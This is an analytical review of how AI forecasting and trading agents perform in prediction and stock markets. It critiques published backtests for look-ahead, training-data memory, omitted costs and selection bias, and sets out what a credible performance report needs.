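AI systems have become very good at forecasting events, but they can still get poor results trading event contracts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus finished in a statistical tie with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. Forecasting contests reward being close to the truth, whereas a trader earns money only by being closer to the truth than the price is, or at least by being on the right side of the price.

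A market's price is itself a good forecast. On a set of questions with market prices, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.109 for the best earlier forecaster based on a language model, which could see the price. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying it. The paper's own system scored 0.075 with access to the price, which suggests that a model can add something. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that the possible improvement on heavily traded Polymarket contracts is between 0.01 and 0.03.

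For a contract with a price q, an agent whose forecast is p, and a true probability w, suppose the agent buys 2 × (p - q) contracts, or bets on No if the number is negative. Its expected profit before costs is

2 × (p - q) × (w - q) = [(w - q)² - (w - p)²] + (p - q)²

The expression in square brackets measures how much closer the agent's forecast is to the truth than the price is. The last term measures how far the forecast is from the price. If p equals q, the profit is zero however accurate the forecast is.

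The last term also means that a worse forecaster can earn more than a better one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives an example in which the true probability is 60% and the price is 50 cents. Forecaster A says 45% and forecaster B says 90%. A is more accurate, with an expected Brier score of 0.26 against 0.33 for B. But A's forecast is below the price, so A buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average. B's forecast is far too high but, like the true probability, is above the price, so B buys Yes and gains 10 cents.

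Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, proved a more general version of the formula. For any standard way of scoring forecasts, there is a matching rule for sizing bets that has a positive expected profit whenever the forecast beats the price on that score and the contract is easy enough to trade. Common rules don't have this property. In one example, three outcomes have prices of 80, 10 and 10 cents, the forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecast has a slightly better Brier score than the prices, but the well-known Kelly criterion, which sizes bets as if the forecast were right, loses an average of 28 cents per dollar spent. The matching rule for Brier scores makes a profit on average with the same forecast.

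Gu and colleagues note that every agent on existing leaderboards that turn AI forecasts into trades has lost money, although several forecast better than the market. Their agent made a profit on Kalshi in a live test with real money, but the test lasted only a month, and one of the authors works for Kalshi's research group.

Agents choose which forecasts to trade on, and this creates a problem that better bet sizing can't fix. An agent that is about as accurate as the market price on average will trade mostly where the two disagree. Some disagreements come from information the market lacks and others from the agent's own errors, and the largest may be the most likely to be mistakes. An average accuracy score weights all questions equally, but the agent's profit or loss depends mainly on the questions with large disagreements.

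Luck also affects profits more than one might expect. An agent that buys contracts at 50 cents, 55% of which come true, earns 5 cents per contract on average before costs, with a standard deviation of about 50 cents. It needs about 400 independent bets to reach a t-statistic of 2, or about 940 with the 1.75-cent fee. In *Prediction Arena*, the six models together had only 700 settled positions on Kalshi.

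### Evidence of real differences between models

In AI-Trader, the models ranked in nearly the same order on US stocks and on crypto, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The Chinese ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the US one and 0.66 with the crypto one. MiniMax, DeepSeek and Claude took the top three places in all three markets, which would have a 1 in 400 chance of happening if the rankings were unrelated. The models' order carried over well between markets, and the poor transfer of strategies that Fan and colleagues stress is mainly true of returns.

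Holding a similar level of cash in both markets can't easily explain this, because cash would help in the falling crypto market and hurt in the rising US one. The result could reflect a general difference in ability, though it comes from six models and a few weeks. DeepSeek-V3.1's rankings are evidence against that explanation, since it came second of six on US stocks in AI-Trader and sixteenth of 21 in LiveTradeBench. The two tests overlapped for most of October but used different stock lists and agent designs.

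*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with the same tools on about 50 tasks covering financial facts, analysis, options and crypto trading. Scores run from 0 to 100. The crypto tests replayed historical prices in four versions: the original, one with random noise, one with false breakouts, and one with planted signals designed to fool common trading rules.

Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 on every version. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded or just bought and held, so false signals would not affect them. The other five averaged between 45 and 52. Google's small open model Gemma3-27B had the best crypto score and the worst score for finding financial facts. It scored 62.7 on the original prices but only 34.2 after the researchers added noise, which suggests that its good result depended on details of one price history.

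Letting a model reason at length before it answered helped with some tasks but not with trading. For Qwen3-32B, it raised the fact-finding score by 26 points and the crypto score by 0.3, and lowered the options score by 0.1. LiveTradeBench (Yu et al.) also found no advantage for reasoning models. A few dozen questions can measure fact-finding, but a trading result from six crypto tasks is much noisier, so the lack of improvement there could hide a small real gain.

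### A test that could isolate ability by domain

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is better at one kind of market than another could design a test as follows:

- Use the same model, agent design and decision schedule in every market, and start and end all the accounts on the same dates.
- Give each account a similar amount of risk, for example by allowing smaller positions in more volatile assets.
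- Name the reference portfolios in advance, such as an index fund for stocks, a basket of coins for crypto, the dollar and carry factors for currencies, and "always No" for event contracts.
- Subtract the return that these exposures explain, and report costs separately.
- Run every combination of model and market several times, then repeat the whole test in later months.

Testing for specialisation requires at least two models, because a model's score in a market also depends on how hard that market was to trade. Suppose that, after adjusting for exposure, model A earns +2% on stocks and -4% on event contracts, while model B earns -1% on both. Model A leads by three points on stocks and trails by three on event contracts. That six-point swing is evidence of specialisation, because a general advantage would give model A a similar lead in both markets.

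Wang's results implied that repeated runs in stocks have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If that holds, the standard error of the swing, which combines four averages, is 4.6 × √(4/k), where k is the number of runs per combination. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes about ten runs per combination, or 40 accounts in all, and more in volatile markets. A swing that appears in two or three periods with different market conditions would be much better evidence than a larger one in a single period.

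For event contracts, the evaluator can also separate forecasting from trading by having the agent write down a probability before it sees the price. Comparing those probabilities with the prices shows whether the model's forecasts contain information that the prices lack. Feeding the same probabilities to several bet-sizing rules then shows how much each rule earns from them. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) takes the second step, replaying stored decisions with the forecasts held fixed to test only the trading rules.

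Published tests meet some of these conditions. LiveTradeBench and Agent Market Arena used the same dates for all their markets, but neither adjusted its returns for exposure. AI-Trader's markets differed in both assets and dates, as did Alpha Arena's two seasons. AI-Trader's results would have been easier to interpret if its crypto accounts had started on 1 October with the others and traded at the same frequency as its US stock accounts.

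## How published claims of market-beating agents hold up

Papers on AI trading agents have often reported gains far above the market's. An early example is FinMem, an agent with a layered memory, though it gained much less when the FINSABER researchers reran it. In *TradingAgents*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a team of agents with different roles trade large technology stocks. MarketSenseAI rates stocks once a month. *MarketSenseAI 2.0* (2025) describes its second version, whose best-known result appears in the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025). *INVESTORBENCH* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in one agent design, and *StockBench* did the same with 13 newer models.

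The last column of the table is what a person would have earned by holding the same stocks, or the index in MarketSenseAI's case.

| System or test | Period | Assets | Reported return | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | Oct 2022 to Apr 2023 | Tesla | +61.8% | -20.5% |
| FinMem | Oct 2022 to Apr 2023 | Microsoft | +23.3% | +21.2% |
| TradingAgents | Jan to Mar 2024 | Apple | +26.6% | -5.2% |
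| TradingAgents | Jan to Mar 2024 | Alphabet | +24.4% | +7.8% |
| TradingAgents | Jan to Mar 2024 | Amazon | +23.2% | +17.1% |
| MarketSenseAI 2.0 | 2023 and 2024 | S&P 100 companies | +125.9% | +73.5% |
| InvestorBench | Oct 2020 to May 2021 | Seven stocks | 13 models, +11.0% to +33.1% | +28.8% |
| StockBench | Mar to Jun 2025 | 20 large US stocks | 13 models, -2.8% to +2.5% | +0.4% |

Among the single stocks, the agents had their largest leads on the two that fell, beating Tesla by 82 percentage points and Apple by 32. They beat Amazon, which rose 17%, by six points. Holding cash would also have beaten Tesla and Apple, but it would not have matched the agents' returns of 62% and 27%.

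MarketSenseAI built its 52-point lead over the index in two years. It returned about 50% a year and the index about 32%, a yearly lead of 18.6 points. That is close to the top of the 8.0% to 18.9% range that *MarketSenseAI 2.0* gives for its excess returns over market indexes. Because this is a lead over an index, part of it could come from style exposure.

### How the designers of FinMem and FinCon used the test period

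According to Xu and colleagues, FinMem's designers chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test itself. The designers ran five trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for that choice. A later benchmark, FinBen, put GPT-4 into FinMem's design and reported a gain of 28.2% on ten stocks over roughly the same months as FinMem's test. It is unclear how FinBen's researchers combined the stocks and runs into that figure, so its confidence interval is hard to interpret.

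FinCon, a team of analyst agents under a manager, traded portfolios of three stocks. Its designers considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Someone choosing stocks on the first day of the test could not have known which companies would be in the news later. The effect on FinCon's returns is unknown, but companies that attract a lot of news have often had large price moves, which give a trading agent more to gain or lose.

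### TradingAgents and its Sharpe ratio of 8

TradingAgents has analysts for company accounts, sentiment, news and technical indicators. Two researchers then argue for and against buying, a trader decides, and a risk team and a fund manager review the decision. Xiao and colleagues reported that the system achieved yearly Sharpe ratios of 8.21 on Apple, 6.39 on Alphabet and 5.60 on Amazon. The survey quoted in the discussion of market regimes attributed these ratios to a rally and suggested that trend following could have matched them. But Apple's shares fell, and the highest ratio that any simple rule or buy-and-hold achieved in the TradingAgents paper was 3.53, for holding Amazon.

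Luck in the daily returns is also a poor explanation. The test covered 61 trading days, so the yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2, and 8.21 is about four standard errors above zero. If Apple moved by about 1% on a typical day, an agent that was always long or short would have had to call the direction correctly on about 70% of the days to reach that ratio. In the earlier example with 400 independent predictions a year, 52.5% was enough for an information ratio of 1.

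A fault in the test is more likely than real foresight on that scale. GPT-4o, one of the models behind the agents, has a stated cutoff of October 2023, so memory is not the obvious explanation. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. A 26.6% gain in three months compounds to about 165% a year, but the paper gives Apple's annual return as 30.5%. Xiao and colleagues wrote that the ratio was above the range they expected, that they had checked the agents' decisions for calculation errors, and that the agents had suffered few setbacks in those months. They tested only three months because each prediction took 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls.

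*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer reproduction, with five stocks over one year. As cited by Xu and colleagues, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after them. Most of the original performance had therefore disappeared before costs, which lowered the ratio by only a further 0.21.

With one year of data, the 95% interval around the reproduction's Sharpe ratio of 0.43 runs from about -1.5 to 2.4. That is too wide to show whether TradingAgents has a small edge or none, but it practically rules out a true ratio near 6 for that year and those stocks. The reproduction used different dates and at least some different stocks, so it is not an exact repeat. Xu and colleagues add that readers can't recompute the 0.43 or account for all the costs from the published results.

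### InvestorBench: seven stocks in a rising market

The stock test in InvestorBench ran from 1 October 2020 to 6 May 2021, a strong period for US shares. Its agent, which builds on FinMem, chose each day whether to buy, sell or hold a single stock. Li and colleagues ran each model five times and published the median run.

The "Average" column in the benchmark's results table lists a 34.1% return for buy-and-hold. That column covers only Tesla, Apple and the Chinese carmaker NIO, although the text describes it as an average over all seven stocks. With Microsoft, Johnson & Johnson, Honeywell and Universal included, buy-and-hold earned 28.8% and the average model earned 24.3%. The benchmark also included tests on cryptocurrency and an exchange-traded fund.

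| Test | Period | Buy and hold | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven stocks | Oct 2020 to May 2021 | +28.8% | 4 of 13 |
| Bitcoin | Apr to Nov 2023 | +21.8% | 3 of 13 |
| Ether | Apr to Nov 2023 | +4.5% | 6 of 13 |
| Exchange-traded fund | Jan to Sep 2020 | +2.1% | 9 of 12 |

One of the four models that beat the seven stocks did so by 0.04 points. More models beat buy-and-hold where the asset had returned little, as one would expect from agents that are often out of the market. The fund test also includes the Covid crash, which could have been covered in the models' training data.

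On some stocks, the agents seem to have done little besides hold. Microsoft's largest fall during the test was 9.428%, and five of the 13 models had exactly that maximum drawdown, so they must have held the stock through the whole fall.

Li and colleagues conclude that proprietary models handle complicated markets better than even the largest open ones, citing Tesla and NIO as the complicated cases. On those two stocks, the three proprietary models earned 49.6% on average, and the three largest general-purpose open models earned 49.5%. These results don't support the claim that proprietary models earn higher returns on these stocks.

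### StockBench: after the cutoff, in a flat market

StockBench avoids the memory problem by testing models on months after their training cutoffs. Each agent started with $100,000 in cash and could trade 20 stocks from the Dow Jones index every day from 3 March to 30 June 2025, a period of 82 trading days. The reference portfolio, which held all 20 stocks in equal weights, gained 0.4% over the period and fell 15.2% at its worst. StockBench ran each model three times and averaged the results.

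The paper's abstract describes most agents as struggling to beat the passive portfolio, but its results section describes most as beating it. The results section is right for this period, since eight of the 13 agents had a higher return than the portfolio and all 13 had a smaller maximum drawdown. Those eight beat the portfolio's return by an average of 1.65 percentage points. Six of the 13 earned less than the roughly 1.3% that T-bills would have returned over the period at 4% a year.

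*StockBench* leaves out trading costs. An agent that sold and rebought a tenth of its account every day, at a cost of 0.05% per order, would have paid 0.8 percentage points over the test, half the average lead.

The researchers also tried lists of 5, 10, 20 and 30 stocks, and concluded that larger portfolios are harder for the models. Kimi-K2 earned -4.6%, +3.2%, +1.9% and -0.5% on the four lists, and GPT-OSS-120B earned -5.7%, +2.5%, -0.4% and -0.9%. But both did worst on the shortest list, and their returns rose and fell together, so which stocks were on the list probably mattered more than how many. A reader can't confirm this without the passive return for each list.

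In two further test periods, every agent trailed the passive portfolio in the downturn of January to April 2025 and beat it in the upturn of May to August. Holding cash would produce the opposite pattern. A lean toward the more volatile stocks on the list could explain the results, though the researchers did not measure the agents' exposures.

### What 18 papers reported

Xu and colleagues examined how well the literature documents such results. They selected 18 papers: 13 on trading systems (including FinMem, FinCon, TradingAgents and MarketSenseAI), one on the InvestorBench benchmark, two on market simulators and two proposing frameworks. They judged each paper on six threats to its conclusions. In 20 of the 108 cases, the threat did not apply, for example because papers on simulators make no claims about investment returns.

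| Threat | What a complete report gives | Complete | Partial | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When each kind of input became available, and the order from signal to trade | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Memory | The model version and its training cutoff for every test, or another control | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | The selection rule and its date, and what happened to companies that dropped out | 0 | 11 | 3 |
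| Costs | Commission and at least one other trading cost | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection and runs | Separate data for choosing and testing, or a correction, and at least three full runs with their spread | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Regimes | Separate results for at least two defined periods | 6 (4 in the text) | 6 | 2 |

No paper was complete on any of the first five threats. On regimes, the review's text counts four papers as adequate (CryptoTrade, FS-ReasoningAgent, HedgeAgents and InvestorBench), but its tables mark six, adding FinCon and TiMi. The text excludes FinCon because it defined only one period, and TiMi because its four cases differ in trading pair but not in period. Four is the correct number under the review's own criterion. Both counts are a minority of the 14 papers to which the question applies.

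Of the ten papers that used real market prices and fully dated their tests, eight had no continuous test that lasted a full year. None corrected for the number of versions tried. TradingAgents was the only paper that discussed neither selection nor repeated runs.

The review shows how little a reader can check, but it does not show that any of the results are false. A team may have filtered its headlines by publication time and not mentioned it. Xu and colleagues did not rerun any of the systems, and they say their labels describe reporting, not validity. They also applied a strict standard, counting a paper as complete on a criterion only if every relevant experiment met it. MarketSenseAI's deduction of five basis points per trade therefore counts as partial. They chose the 18 papers by hand, so the counts cannot be generalized to the whole field.

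Reruns are more direct evidence, and the published ones have mostly weakened the original claims. FinMem's gain on Tesla shrank by two thirds or more, TradingAgents lost nearly all of its Sharpe ratio, and the five agents in *Profit Mirage* earned much less after their model's cutoff. Reruns that confirm an old result are less interesting to publish, so the published ones may also be a biased sample. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary for the University of Texas business school, Sury claims that the agents in *Profit Mirage* never had any alpha, but *Profit Mirage* compared two half-years, which can't establish that.

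### The argument of The Alpha Illusion

In *The Alpha Illusion*, which reports the TradingAgents reproduction, Ye, Han and colleagues accept that the early systems were useful research. But they object to presenting a Sharpe ratio from a short backtest inside the model's training period as if it showed that the system would work with real money. They argue that public evidence is not yet enough to distinguish predictive skill from the effects of leaked information, missing costs, short samples, and stories that a model fits to past prices.

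They also name three gaps that they think would remain after a perfect test. The blog harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, quotes them:

- A model's stated confidence is not a probability that anyone can trade on.
- Being good at explaining a trade does not make a model good at the arithmetic of carrying it out.
- A model's prior beliefs can give the account factor exposures that nobody has disclosed.

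In Alpha Arena, the models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to their results. In StockBench, models miscalculated share quantities. Reasoning models made this error less often but broke the required reply format more often. Wang's agents took on more market exposure when they saw real company names.

However, these gaps look common but probably not permanent. The best AI forecasters now tie with professionals on Metaculus, so models can evidently produce usable probabilities for some questions. An evaluator can use a regression to measure an undisclosed exposure.

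Ye and colleagues recommend using the language model to extract information from news and company filings, a separate statistical model to make the forecast, and other modules to size the trades and control risk. This makes faults easier to find, but the system would still need testing, because a language model extracting information from an old article can draw on training data about what happened next.

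### Results in the agents' favour

Several researchers report gains from agents that work on current data. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) compared Spanish share portfolios picked by Perplexity, Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek with the IBEX-35, the main Spanish index. The portfolios beat the index by 0.35% a month when the models were asked plain questions, which was not significant. The lead was 2.24% a month with structured prompts and 3.04% with prompts that made the models write out their reasoning, the latter with an average t-statistic of 2.45.

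A lead of 3.04% a month compounds to 43% a year. The t-statistic and the information ratio of 0.68 are consistent if the ratio is monthly and the test lasted about 13 months, so the test probably covered one year in one market. It compared returns with an index, not a factor model. Still, the result suggests that a poor result from a plain prompt is weak evidence of what a careful prompt could do.

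Chen and Pu's daily ranking of large US companies had a significant alpha with every factor list, and they estimate the yearly gain at about 46%. That matches the lower of their two published six-factor alphas, and the higher one would be 84% a year. Their signals were live, so the model could not have remembered the outcomes from its training data, but the mismatch in trading hours could still have contributed to the gain.

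MarketSenseAI has had the most thorough follow-up, which its own builders carried out. Fatouros and Metaxas generated every rating live, so their test avoids look-ahead, and the S&P 500 picks beat nearly all random portfolios. They conclude that such systems can find alpha beyond what classical factor models capture. The published p-value of 0.024 for the ratings' information coefficient corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.047. On the S&P 100, the index behind the original 125.9% claim, the picks were not significantly better than random ones. The follow-up therefore supports a modest edge on the S&P 500, but not one as large as originally claimed.

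Fatouros tells readers on the trading platform eToro that the same engine selects the stocks for a portfolio there. The claim is more serious because real money is at stake, but that money also gives Fatouros a reason to promote it. The portfolio's full record after costs, along with its exposures, would be better evidence.

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 ± 0.22 over 20 seeds for a system that traded without seeing company names, from January to 1 August 2025. The 0.22 covers only the spread between runs, and testing on just seven months of one market adds a standard error of about 1.3. In a longer test over 2024 and 2025, the system did well in volatile markets and had less alpha in steadily rising ones.

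The paper on TiMi, one of the 18 reviewed systems, describes live trading with fees, funding payments and slippage protection. Xu and colleagues could not obtain TiMi's cost records, and found that the paper does not reconcile its backtest, simulated and live results with one another.

### Agents with an edge of their own

A stronger defense of commercial agents is that the published tests mostly use general-purpose models with public prices and headlines, which a trading firm would not rely on alone. Wang, who found no significant alpha in 91 such runs, agrees that an agent with proprietary data or a tested signal is a different system. Wang also thinks agents are better suited to carrying out a trading plan than to inventing one. When GPT-5.6 Luna had a rule to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or risk-off markets, its share in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 percentage points, with a drop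 in all six pairs of runs.

Following a rule reliably is useful only if the rule is good. Wang also gave the agent a rule based on trends and news. Its return rose by 4.3 points, but the interval ran from -8.8 to +17.0, which is too wide to show that the rule helped.

The negative results for general-purpose agents don't settle what a firm with private data can do. They also don't make such a firm's claims more believable, since outsiders can't check them. Even a profitable signal doesn't show that the language model contributed anything. To test that, the builder should also trade the same signal with a fixed rule and no language model, at the same exposure and costs. If the fixed rule earns as much, the profit came from the signal, not the language model.

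### What a credible report must contain

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It made money | Account value after all costs, with exact dates, the way orders were filled, and every run, including failed ones |
| It beat the market | All of the above, plus a reference portfolio named in advance, a stock list fixed before the test, the average share invested, and the spread over several runs |
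| It has alpha | All of the above, plus market and style exposures, the alpha's standard error, the number of versions tried, a random-choice control, and a check for look-ahead and memory |
| It will generalise | All of the above, plus results for the unchanged agent in new periods, with at least one rise and one fall, and on assets its builder did not use for tuning |

By this standard, the three-month TradingAgents test shows only that the agents' trades in three stocks were profitable in a simulation without documented costs. MarketSenseAI's S&P 500 test comes closer to the third row, but 19 months of ratings from one system are too few to reach the fourth.

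The number of versions tried is the hardest item to supply afterwards, because a builder who kept no log cannot reconstruct it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions, each run five times. A builder who reports the best five-run average has picked from 12 results, while one who reports the best single run has picked from 60. If the versions are equally good and single runs vary by 4.6 points, as Wang's repeated runs imply, the best average will typically be about 3 points too high and the best single run almost 11 points too high.
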